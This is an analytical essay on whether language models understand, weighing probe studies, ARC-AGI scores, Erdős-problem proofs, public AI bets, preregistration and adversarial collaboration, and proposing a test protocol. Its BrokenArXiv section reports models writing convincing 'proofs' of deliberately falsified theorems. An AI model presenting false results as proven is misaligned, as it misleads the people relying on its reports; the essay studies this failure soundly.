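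Inflationists can say that a model has a better mechanism that nobody has found yet. This was true of the Othello model while researchers were probing for black and white pieces. It was a good hypothesis because it implied that linear probes with different labels would succeed, and they did. Anyone who claims that the taxi models have a hidden, accurate map should say what the map would let the models do. If it wouldn't help them take a detour, it is hard to see in what sense they have a map.

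Deflationists can also accept that a mechanism works but reject it as evidence of understanding because it isn't human. Millière and Rathkopf call this mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that any substantial difference from the human strategy shows that a model's solution lacks generality. They argue that competence depends on how general and flexible a method is. A lookup table of sums isn't competent at addition because it fails on any sum it doesn't contain. A general algorithm for addition is competent even if no person would use it.

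One objection is that human thought is the right standard because people are the only undisputed example of thinking in language and models learn from text that people wrote. Millière and Rathkopf reply that human abilities are a good starting point for the search but not a requirement. If an ability were defined partly by its physical basis in humans, a model running on silicon would automatically lack it, and experiments would be irrelevant.

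The accusation of chauvinism is fair when someone dismisses the rotation method because people don't add by multiplying cosines. But someone who objects that a bag of heuristics covers only some numbers is applying the standard that Millière and Rathkopf themselves propose, which is generality. They also warn against the opposite mistake, in which researchers find a human-like feature that contributes little to what a large network does and credit the model with a human way of thinking that it doesn't use.

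### Why behavioural tests are still necessary

Friedman and Duede argue that researchers can't identify a mental state such as belief from activations alone. A probe trained on true and false sentences might be tracking expert consensus rather than truth, since the two largely overlap. One early probe for truth, trained only on affirmative sentences, failed on sentences containing "not".

Friedman and Duede's main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A lawyer may accept a client's innocence for the trial without believing it. Both states guide action and have to fit with other commitments, so a probe could easily fail to distinguish them. To tell them apart, an observer has to vary the evidence and the practical stakes, because belief should follow the evidence, while acceptance may change with the stakes. Friedman and Duede therefore call for severe tests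 of behaviour across many settings, with different prompts, tools, conversation histories and training.

They borrow an argument from neuroscience about weakly electric fish, which sense their surroundings through electric fields. Scientists realized only after watching the fish catch prey that prey produce narrow signals, while the broad signals used in earlier experiments resemble communication. When they tried narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

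This argument is strong against conclusions drawn from probes alone. The taxi models support it, since probes found the right location in models that couldn't cope with detours. The argument is weaker against interventions in a task with fixed rules. The Othello intervention was also a demanding behavioural test, because researchers used it to predict which moves would become legal in positions that can't occur in a real game. Behavioural evidence alone is insufficient too. Before the modular-addition networks' scores rose, only examining their internals could reveal the general method.

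Internal evidence has narrowed three disputes. Deflationists can no longer argue that a system trained only to predict the next item can't represent the situation behind the text, and inflationists can no longer infer a coherent representation from near-perfect predictions or a successful probe. Neither side can assume that a model either memorizes or uses a general method but not both, because the addition networks did both at once. Researchers have traced too few answers from the chatbots people use every day to say how often those chatbots use each kind of mechanism.

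## Which results of 2019 to 2026 told the views apart

"Models understand" and "models don't understand" are too vague to make any particular result probable, so people can choose the weights in the averaged likelihood ratio to get the score they want. The ratio is more useful when each side names a specific version of its view. The first two versions in the table are deflationary and the last two are inflationary.

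| Version | What the model does | Where it should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Only lookup | Retrieves stored answers, perhaps with changed names or numbers | Problems with no close copy in the training text |
| Only narrow shortcuts | Applies rules that each work for one kind of question | Questions that break the rule |
| A general but uneven capacity | Applies methods to new problems, but unreliably when a task is long, rare or oddly worded | Some easy tasks as well as hard ones |
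| Human-like understanding | Solves problems and notices mistakes about as well as a competent person | Where competent people fail |

The most informative results come from tests whose designers ruled out an excuse before anyone knew the score.

### A test designed by a sceptic

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019 and kept some of its tasks secret. He thought that high scores on familiar tasks revealed little about intelligence, because developers can raise them by adding training data. Each ARC task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule and needs only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry.

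Language models did badly on Chollet's ARC tasks for five years. GPT-3 solved none and GPT-4o about 5 percent. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent within the organizers' spending limit, and 87.5 percent with about 172 times as much computation. Lookup alone can't easily explain this, since the tasks were secret and their rules differed. A deflationist could still point out that OpenAI had trained o3 on public tasks in the same format. Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never seen, but didn't consider it generally intelligent because it still failed some very easy ones.

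ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, released a second version in March 2025. Reasoning models at first scored below 10 percent on it, though at least two people had solved each task. By December the best model had passed 50 percent.

The third version, from March 2026, consists of small turn-based games. Nobody tells the model the rules or the goal, so it has to explore, guess what counts as winning and plan its moves. The best model at launch scored 0.5 percent. In September, OpenAI's new model scored 62.7 percent with one kind of test software and 99.9 percent with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

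Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that even models that finished a game would need many more moves than people. For a human baseline, it had about 500 members of the public play the games and took the median number of moves among those who completed each level. This baseline is demanding because it leaves out everyone who got stuck. With the more helpful software, Astra used fewer moves than the baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize reports that its expectation was wrong, except for models that try moves by brute force.

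The result is strong evidence only against lookup, because the games that produced these scores were unpublished and a stored answer helps little in an unfamiliar game. It also counts against trial and error, which would have taken more moves than people needed. The familiar-method claim still partly stands, because ARC Prize publishes some of its games, and a developer could train a model on those and on thousands of imitations. The games are also simple in that the same move in the same position always has the same effect.

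ARC Prize said at the launch, and again after Astra's result, that a perfect score would not prove that a model had artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. So it did not invent this reservation to explain away the score. An inflationist may still suspect that the organizers will always find another test, but Chollet has said the series will end when nobody can devise tasks that ordinary people find easy and models find hard.

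### "The tools did it"

The software around a model, called a harness, gives it the state of the game, passes on its moves and determines what it remembers. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter harness, it keeps its hidden reasoning between requests, and the software condenses long conversations.

OpenAI had argued for the second arrangement before Astra came out. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness understated the abilities of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With the two settings on, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

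ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses at each level of "reasoning effort", a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own coverage made this comparison, and gives Astra's 62.7 percent against Sol's 7.8 percent as the fair one.

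Each side can explain the gap between the harnesses in its own favor. An inflationist can describe the Standard harness as a task demand, since people playing a game don't forget their reasoning after each move. A deflationist can credit the software with Astra's near-perfect score. But the saved reasoning and condensed conversation add nothing about a game that Astra didn't work out by playing it. The same two settings only tripled Sol's score. Even if OpenAI started from 7.8 percent, tripling that gives about 23 percent, so the software can't have produced 99.9 percent without a much better model.

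The Standard scores are also oddly unstable. Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort, which is hard to explain if the score measures only how well it works out games. The score probably also measures how well Astra takes notes. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it treats every company's model alike and because a future AGI should cope with it. Those reasons support using the harness to rank models, but they don't show that a score below 100 percent reflects a lack of reasoning.

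In another set-up, Astra could write and run code. For a maze game with guards and patrols, it wrote a program to find routes, then programs for fighting and for predicting the patrols. ARC Prize describes such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because the human players could not run code. But Astra wrote the tools itself, for a game it had just encountered, so the objection that the tools solved the game is much weaker than it would be if someone else had supplied a finished solver.

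### "The next model will do it"

Inflationists who blame a failure on the current model have often been right that a later one would pass. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness rose from 0.5 to 62.7 percent in six months, and scores on olympiad proofs rose almost as fast. But a later model's success doesn't show that the earlier one understood, and it does little to tell the views apart, because deflationists also expect more training to raise scores.

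A related excuse is that the current model can already pass, but nobody has prompted it properly. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a famous conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Intrinsic Perspective's newsletter essay *Dumbo Could Already Fly* objected that OpenAI had no control. The company couldn't show that the new model was better without showing that earlier models couldn't have done the same. The result might instead have come from a long search through many problems, an unusually easy problem or better prompting.

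In August OpenAI announced ten more results, this time from Astra. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a remark that two earlier models, Sol and Anthropic's Fable, then proved one of the ten in their ordinary chat interfaces. This gives the excuse some support, since the earlier models may have had the ability before anyone tried. But the comparison isn't clean, because by then people knew the problem had a solution, and a chatbot with web access could have looked for it.

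### Problems nobody had solved

A problem listed as unsolved may still have a solution in the training text, because solutions often go unnoticed. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists more than a thousand problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős on a website. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten of the unsolved ones, but the solutions were already in print (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

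Two months later, a team led from Google DeepMind tried this systematically. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) describes running a Gemini-based mathematics program on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. An automatic checker kept 212 answers, and mathematicians were able to grade 200 of them. They found 137 wrong. Another 50 were correct only for a flawed or misread version of the question. Of the 13 that solved the intended problem, eight already had solutions in the literature and five seemed new.

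The team had counted nine new solutions, rather than five, until it searched further and asked outside experts. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had already settled one problem, and another closely resembled a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. For three of the eight problems with solutions already in print, the program seemed to have found its own solution. The researchers checked its reasoning logs for copying but couldn't rule out that it had absorbed the idea in training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism". They judge that none of the five new solutions would merit a research paper. In late 2025, a deflationist who guessed that the answer was already in print would have been right about eight of the 13 solutions.

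*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a test by Epoch AI, a research institute, that ruled out several excuses at once. From the 652 problems still open in August 2026, Bloom chose 68 conjectures, each hard enough that a person's solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Five models tried each conjecture once, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt, no internet access and no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

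The mathematician Terence Tao had complained that companies announce their successes but not their failures, and often leave out the cost and the amount of human guidance. Epoch's test has a fixed list of problems and a fixed budget, so a reader can see that Astra failed 66 times. It also includes the control requested in the newsletter essay. All five models had the same tools, including algebra software and 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, so the tools can't explain why only Astra succeeded.

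One of Astra's two results is about the primes that divide at least one sum of two numbers from a set of *n* different whole numbers. For 1, 2 and 3, the sums are 3, 4 and 5, and the primes are 2, 3 and 5. In 1934 Erdős and Paul Turán proved that the number of these primes grows at least as fast as log *n*, and Erdős later asked for a proof that it grows faster. Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as the square root of *n*. Ignoring constant factors, this raises the proven minimum for a million numbers from about 14 primes to 1,000.

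Epoch made further attempts with larger budgets, and Astra solved five of the 68 at least once. All the attempts together cost more than 220,000 dollars. Astra proved the result about sums in all four attempts, and on first inspection it used three different arguments. Lookup explains this poorly, because a model reciting one overlooked proof should give the same proof each time.

The averaged ratio depends heavily on the chance of an overlooked proof, as some invented numbers show. Suppose there is a 0.1 chance that the training text contained a proof of at least one of the 68 conjectures, and that a model that could only look things up would then have a 0.5 chance of finding it and writing it in Lean. Such a model has a 0.05 chance of solving at least one conjecture. If a model with a general but uneven capacity has a 0.4 chance, Astra's result favours the second version by 8 to 1. If the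 chance of an overlooked proof is 0.5 instead, the ratio falls to 1.6 to 1. The Gemini project makes the higher figure reasonable for obscure problems, but mathematicians have studied most of Bloom's 68 closely for decades, so an overlooked proof is much less likely there.

The familiar-method claim can again be defended. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions to open problems often combine existing techniques, and that a small adjustment everyone had missed may solve even a famous problem. Anyone who defends the claim this way has to accept that models using familiar methods can now produce mathematics worth publishing.

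By 29 October 2026, people and models had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). OpenAI solved many of them in a single release of proofs that month. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) counts 722 papers on 372 open problems in the release, and claims that the release shocked even the most adamant sceptics about AI in mathematics. Bloom had fixed his list in August, so we at least know how many problems the 17 were solved from, which most announcements don't tell us. But the solvers didn't have a fixed budget or a common procedure, so the 17 are weaker evidence about any one model than Epoch's own run.

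First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, uses problems that its contributors have solved but not published. Nature described its second round, in June 2026, as the first test to combine research-level problems, no contamination and formal marking by mathematicians. The organizers ran four AI systems on ten problems, and solutions to seven of them received at least one passing grade. They had reason to guard against contamination, because a solution to one of the first-round problems had soon turned up online.

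### Whether anyone can check that a result is new

In *The Refutability Gap*, Mossel (2026) argues that claims of machine reasoning are not yet scientific because nobody can refute them. Companies keep their training text secret, so outsiders can't check whether a supposed discovery was already in it. They also update their models, which makes experiments hard to repeat, and rarely publish the conversation that led to a result.

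A revised version, *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, changes the choice to one between reasoning and uncredited copying. Mossel adds that the user, rather than the model, usually declares a result new, after the model reports that a search found nothing. Mossel wants developers to publish the training code, searchable training data, the model and the full transcript for every claimed discovery. IBM already publishes the first three for its Granite models.

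Mossel is right that keeping the data secret leaves room for an excuse, and the fall from nine new solutions to five shows how easily careful people can overlook a source. But secrecy helps the other side equally, because nobody can refute the claim that "the proof was in there somewhere" without seeing the data. Publishing the data would help less than Mossel's proposal implies, because a proof may be worded differently or written in another language, and Mossel concedes that it could be hard to find even with full access.

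A claim about many problems is easier to refute than a claim about one. If models succeed by finding overlooked solutions, people should keep finding the sources afterwards, as they did for the Gemini project. If they find few for the 17 solved problems on Bloom's list, this explanation will become steadily less plausible, even if the training text stays secret. Mossel suggests a similar check, comparing how well models answer questions about older and newer knowledge.

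*From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a stricter experiment proposed by the number theorist Peter Sarnak. A theorem-proving program would have to decide the Ramanujan conjecture without outside data or theory. This would rule out familiar methods as well as stored answers, but no person has met that standard. Pierre Deligne's proof in the 1970s relied on theory that others had spent years building. Success would therefore be very strong evidence of a general capacity, while failure would be only weak evidence against one.

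### Proofs of false theorems

The strongest opposing result also comes from mathematics. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes how the MathArena researchers, who run the tests on new competitions, built BrokenArXiv in spring 2026 from 87 statements in recent research papers. They altered each statement so that it must be false if the paper is right, for example by reversing the direction of an implication, and asked models to prove it. A model passed if it recognized that the statement was false or said that it couldn't prove it, and failed if it offered a proof. Another language model graded the responses, and the researchers checked its grades by hand.

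| Model | Score on 2026 olympiad proofs | Score on BrokenArXiv |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 60.7% | 14.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 51.2% | 13.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 4.5% |

Most of these models can write a correct proof for a hard problem they have never seen, but they can also write a convincing "proof" of a false statement. A good mathematician trying to prove such a statement would usually get stuck and start to doubt it. The scores are therefore evidence against the claim that these models understand proof as humans do.

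An inflationist can reply that the instruction caused the failure. A request to prove something implies that it is true, and developers train models to do as users ask. People might also trust the request, but the published scores include no people for comparison. If the reply is right, scores should rise sharply when researchers ask whether the statement is true without telling the model to prove it. The instruction can't fully excuse the failure, because an honest attempt to prove a false statement should still break down, and GPT-5.5 resisted the same instruction in most cases. The scores date from May 2026 and don't include GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show whether newer models have the problem.

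Gemini 3.1 Pro is convenient for comparing all four versions at once, because it came out before the olympiad, did well there and did badly on BrokenArXiv. The probabilities in the table are invented, and the calculation assumes that the four versions start out equally likely and that the two results are independent under each version.

| Version | Chance of the olympiad score | Chance of the BrokenArXiv score | Both | Confidence afterwards |
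|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only lookup | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 | 5% |
| Only narrow shortcuts | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 24% |
| General but uneven capacity | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.240 | 63% |
| Human-like understanding | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.030 | 8% |

The 0.05 in the last row is an assumed 0.1 chance that the instruction is misleading enough to matter, multiplied by an assumed 0.5 chance that a model with human-like understanding would then score this badly. An inflationist who puts the first chance at 0.8 gets 0.4 instead, which leaves human-like understanding and a general but uneven capacity at 41 percent each. Asking the neutral question would show whether 0.8 is reasonable.

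### Ten results compared

The table applies the same reasoning to results from 2019 to 2026. Each row lists the version of a view that the result weakened most, the best excuse its defenders have left, and what they must concede to use it.

| Result | Version damaged | Excuse that remained | What it cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS (2019): systems fail where word overlap misleads | A general capacity, in the systems tested | Later models will do better | Gave up those systems; GPT-3 later did better |
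| Othello model (2022): changing its internal board changes its moves | Only lookup | A board game is too simple to generalize from | Gives up the claim that training on prediction yields only surface statistics |
| GSM-Symbolic (2024): irrelevant statements mislead models | Human-like understanding | People also expect every detail to matter | Needs people to make the same errors, which the study didn't test |
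| "Embers of Autoregression" tasks on o1 (2024): improbable answers are harder to decode | Human-like understanding | Probability biases a real procedure | Gives up equal reliability on common and rare tasks |
| Tower of Hanoi (2025): accuracy collapses as disks are added | Human-like understanding | Small errors accumulate | Admits that the models didn't catch their own mistakes |
| Potemkin understanding (2025): correct definitions, wrong applications | Human-like understanding | People may do the same | Needs a human error rate of about a quarter on classification |
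| MathArena (2026): high scores on new olympiad proofs | Only lookup | The models had practised the methods | Admits that they can choose and apply a method to a new problem |
| BrokenArXiv (2026): models "prove" false statements | Human-like understanding | The instruction implied that the statements were true | Needs scores to rise when the question is neutral |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026): Astra learns unfamiliar games | Only lookup and trial and error | Practice on similar games, or help from the harness | Has to explain why the same settings helped Sol so much less |
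| Epoch's Erdős problems (2026): two of 68 solved | Only lookup | Known techniques in a new combination | Admits that such combinations can be publishable mathematics |

Of these results, only HANS counts against the view that models have a general but uneven capacity to understand, partly because that view fits almost any mixture of successes and failures. It deserves credit only when its defenders say in advance where the unevenness will appear. McCoy and colleagues made such a prediction for their ciphers, though they derived it from how developers train models rather than from a theory of understanding. To earn the same credit, inflationists need to predict which easy tasks a strong model will fail.

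## What a fair advance commitment would contain

An advance commitment is a public statement, made before a test, of which results would count against a view and which excuses its holder will not use. A prediction protects against excuses only if the people who make it also say what they will conclude from the result. People have come close to making such commitments by betting, registering their experiments in advance and designing experiments with their opponents.

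### Public bets

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader, Vitor, $100 that image generators would learn to follow complicated instructions within three years. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Vitor thought such errors showed that these systems had no internal model of the world, and said that language models failed in the same way.

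Alexander gives the terms of his bet in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. On 1 June 2025, he and his opponent would give the best available model five agreed prompts and generate ten images for each. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one image was right in every detail. If they disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide.

Alexander declared victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, counting three prompts that Google's Imagen had got right. Imagen refused to draw people, so he had asked for robots instead, and he accepted a robot in a little hat as a farmer. Readers objected, and Edwin Chen had the professional data labellers at his company, Surge AI, judge the images. They found that Imagen had got only one prompt right, and Alexander withdrew his claim. In January 2024 they judged that DALL-E 3 had got two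 right. In June 2025 ChatGPT's 4o model got all five right, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won.

In his announcement, Alexander reminded Vitor to pay but included no reply from him. Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent critic of generative AI who had taken no part in the bet, replied publicly in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*. He accepted that Alexander had won but denied that the model had mastered the skill. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. Marcus asked 4o for five new characters on a stage, including a one-armed person and a bear with three heads, and it failed four times in a row.

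Alexander also found a long prompt that 4o got wrong. He suggested that the model was like a person trying to remember a request after hearing it once, but admitted that he couldn't prove this. Both men could keep their views because the terms had not included any new prompts or said what a win would show. Marcus's contamination excuse explains only part of the result, since he also reports that 4o correctly drew a new scene he had made up, a scientist in a nightclub with a blue frisbee and a red basketball.

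The terms were also lenient. A model that got only one image in ten right, with independent attempts, would still produce a correct image for a given prompt 65 percent of the time and win the bet 77 percent of the time. Chen, in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, expected Alexander to win by 2025 but asked how well the bet measured image understanding.

Two writers on AI risk, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, were more careful about what their wager would show. In 2021 they disagreed about whether an AI system would win gold at an International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it 8 percent and Yudkowsky at least 16. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano explained in advance what each result would mean. Because Yudkowsky had given gold twice the probability, a gold medal would favour his judgment by 2 to 1, while no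 gold would favour Christiano's by only 1.1 to 1. Christiano would also raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 percent to perhaps 40 after a gold, but would not change it after a silver or bronze.

Traders on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* still disputed the wording, arguing about whether a new model could qualify by solving the 2024 problems, until Christiano ruled that only the 2025 contest would count. He then required the system to finish each day's problems in four and a half hours and submit one proof per problem, with no partial credit, and barred companies from trying a hundred systems and reporting whichever won.

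In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced a score of 35 out of 42, the minimum for gold. The market resolved in Yudkowsky's favour, and according to a comment under the original post, Christiano confirmed it. He had already written that his first guess, that gold by 2025 was not achievable, was a classic case of overestimating how hard tasks in one's own field are.

Christiano's concession settled who had won, but the olympiad was a poor test of mathematical ability. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything they had solved. A model slightly better than its predecessors and one much better would probably both have scored 35. Terence Tao, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, said that extra time, hints or choosing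 the best of several answers could turn a student who might miss bronze into a reliable gold medallist. He refused to comment on any company's own results unless it had disclosed its method before the contest. Google had given its model general hints and a collection of good solutions, which Christiano's conditions did not forbid.

The largest of these bets is still open. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (December 2024) sets out a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. It lists ten tasks, such as following the plot of a new film, mastering almost any new video game within hours and writing a Pulitzer-calibre book. If AI systems can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity chosen by Brundage. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity chosen by Marcus. At those odds, Brundage should accept only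 if he is at least 91 percent confident of winning.

Alexander and Vitor never agreed what success on their prompts would show. Marcus and Brundage do agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence, but they don't say what seven would show. They had not yet named the judges, who will have broad discretion in interpreting terms such as "Pulitzer-calibre". They also softened one task after signing. It originally required AI systems to translate arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Now the proofs may rely only on theorems in existing libraries or within a short reach of them, and the page limit for that reach is still to be announced. The change is sensible, but it makes the bet easier for Brundage to win after both men had agreed the odds.

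### Preregistration

Researchers who preregister a study file a dated hypothesis and analysis plan before they collect any data. The practice is still uncommon in language-technology research, according to *TypedCSIP* (2026), a study of software that classifies conflicts between Chinese laws. Its researchers promised to do 18 runs and no more, so they couldn't keep going until they liked the result.

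A judging rule written in ordinary language is easy to reword after an inconvenient result. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) evaluated GPT-5.5 and two other leading models on invented physics, and locked its criteria before any data were produced. If a real flaw turned up later, the original file stayed in place so that anyone could see the first commitment.

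*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) gives each protocol's date and, for most of them, a fingerprint, which is a short string calculated from a file that changes if even one character of the file changes. Researchers can therefore publish the fingerprint, keep the file secret and later show that they haven't altered it. A fingerprint doesn't prevent someone from registering ten predictions and revealing only the one that came true. The paper guards against this by also listing a protocol with a null result, one with an unsupported hypothesis and one that nobody ran.

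Preregistration normally works because the data don't exist yet, but a researcher can try a released language model on hundreds of prompts in an afternoon and then "preregister" the one that worked. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers register the whole experiment and run it on the first suitable model released afterwards. In their template, researchers specify the exact prompts and settings, how they will handle unreadable answers, and a definition of "suitable" precise enough for an outsider to apply.

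They tested the idea on questions with known answers. In one task, models had to say which of two days' food diaries contained fewer calories, and the second day was lower about half the time. A configuration, meaning a set of prompts and settings, counted as rigged if the model chose the second day at least 53 percent of the time. Of the configurations rigged for one model, 72.7 percent were not rigged for the next. In a second task, about spotting AI-written peer reviews, the figure was 73.9 percent. Thomas and colleagues then preregistered their own experiment, and six of the seven configurations that had misled the previous model did not mislead the next one, Grok 4.20.

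Luck alone could produce nearly as much protection as was reported for the food-diary task. The test used 100 pairs of diaries, and a model that guessed at random on each pair would reach 53 percent about 31 percent of the time. A successor that also guessed at random would then miss that threshold 69 percent of the time. But the researchers report that the protection remained substantial under several stress tests, and the peer-review task doesn't have an even split. The proposal is still sound, because nobody can tune a prompt on a model that doesn't exist yet.

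Preregistration binds only the people who sign it. An opponent who had no say in the design can still call the questions unfair.

### Experiments that opponents design together

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together. *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (McQueen and Müller, 2026) traces the first explicit example to 1988, when two teams with conflicting results on goal setting ran joint experiments. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the method as an alternative to exchanges of critiques, replies and rejoinders.

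Kahneman also used it on his own work. He and Angus Deaton had reported in 2010 that happiness stops rising with income above a certain level, and Matthew Killingsworth later found that it keeps rising. In 2023 Killingsworth, Kahneman and Barbara Mellers reanalysed Killingsworth's data together and found that happiness levelled off only among the least happy people. They concluded that the 2010 questions couldn't distinguish degrees of happiness among fairly happy people. Kahneman thus co-wrote a paper that said he had overstated his result and identified the faulty auxiliary assumption about the questionnaire.

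The most ambitious collaboration tested two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex playing a central part. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and the network is probably at the back of the cortex. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan, *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, two years before the results. Proponents of both theories had agreed which findings would count as a pass or a failure, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

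Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) report the outcome in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. They recorded the brain activity of 256 people looking at faces, objects and letters, using one of three methods for each person. The workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image appeared and another when it vanished, but the second burst was generally missing. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronized for as long as the image was visible, but they didn't.

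The design removed some excuses in advance. The images were clear and people paid attention to them, so weak signals would be hard to blame. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* adds that insensitive instruments can't explain the missing burst, because the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when the images appeared. Integrated information theorists had also said beforehand that their prediction about where the brain holds information on what a person sees was not critical to their theory. That excuse was fair because everyone could see it before the results.

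The experiment left theorists one large excuse, because it tested where in the brain each theory places consciousness. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that theorists could change the location and keep the mathematical or computational core. Leading proponents, including Stanislas Dehaene and Giulio Tononi, co-wrote the paper, which concludes that the results substantially challenge key tenets of both theories. But the consortium declined to give a verdict, and workspace theorists published their own reading of the same data. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) has since set out plans for tests on other primates and mice. The collaboration weakened specific claims, but both cores survived because nobody had agreed what would count against them.

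### A protocol for language models

A fair test of a language model could combine Christiano's stated consequences, the locked files used in preregistration and the joint design used in the consciousness experiments. Before anyone runs it, the two sides would do the following.

1. **Name the capacity and the version of each view.** "Understanding" is too broad. "Solving school-level word problems however someone words them" is narrow enough, and the dispute could be between a model that has only narrow shortcuts and one with a general but uneven capacity. Both sides also agree what a result would show about other capacities, which may be nothing.
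2. **List the auxiliary hypotheses and check them.** Each side writes down everything that could make the test misleading, such as contamination or unclear wording, and applies the four questions for any auxiliary hypothesis. They settle what they can with a small pilot.
3. **Fix the conditions.** These include the exact model and settings, the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and the rule for unreadable answers. The token budget should be large enough that the pilot produces no cut-off answers.
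4. **Write fresh problems together.** Each side writes half and can challenge the other's for ambiguity. The referee reports the two halves separately, so that a reader can see whether one side wrote unusually easy or tricky problems.
5. **Test people too.** A group of people answers the same problems with similar time and tools. Without them, nobody can tell a model's weakness from a difficult question, as in the study of potemkin understanding.
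6. **State the losing result.** Each side gives the score that would count against it and says how far its confidence would fall.
7. **Give up unlisted excuses.** Anyone who thinks of a new explanation afterwards may test it in a new experiment, but the verdict stands until they do. The only exception is a defective item, such as a puzzle with no solution, which the referee removes under a rule agreed beforehand.
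8. **Name a referee.** Alexander's first claim of victory shows why the referee shouldn't be a bettor. The referee should have no stake, and the markers shouldn't know which answers came from the model.

### A worked example

Suppose a model solves 90 percent of word problems in their usual wording. A deflationist thinks the model relies on familiar phrasing and predicts 75 percent on reworded problems. An inflationist expects some unevenness and predicts 85 percent. They agree that a fall of more than 10 points will count against the inflationist and a smaller fall will count against the deflationist. In a pilot test, people did equally well on both wordings, so the rewording didn't make the problems harder for them.

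The measured fall will differ from the true one by chance. If each condition has *n* independent problems, with true accuracies *p₁* and *p₂*, the typical size of that error is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

If the deflationist is right and each condition has 600 problems, the typical error is √(0.09/600 + 0.1875/600), or about 2.15 points. The true fall of 15 points is 5 points above the cut-off, or 2.3 times the typical error, so the deflationist would lose despite being right about 1 percent of the time. If the inflationist is right, the typical error is 1.9 points, and they would lose despite being right about 0.4 percent of the time.

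| Problems in each condition | Deflationist is right but loses | Inflationist is right but loses |
|---|---|---|
| 600 independent problems | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| 200 independent problems | 9.0% | 6.5% |
| 600 versions of 60 templates, worst case | 23% | 20% |

The last row assumes that a model that fails one version of a template fails all ten, so the 600 problems count as only 60. The true figure would be between the first and last rows. GSM-Symbolic had this weakness, and the easiest remedy is to write more separate problems.

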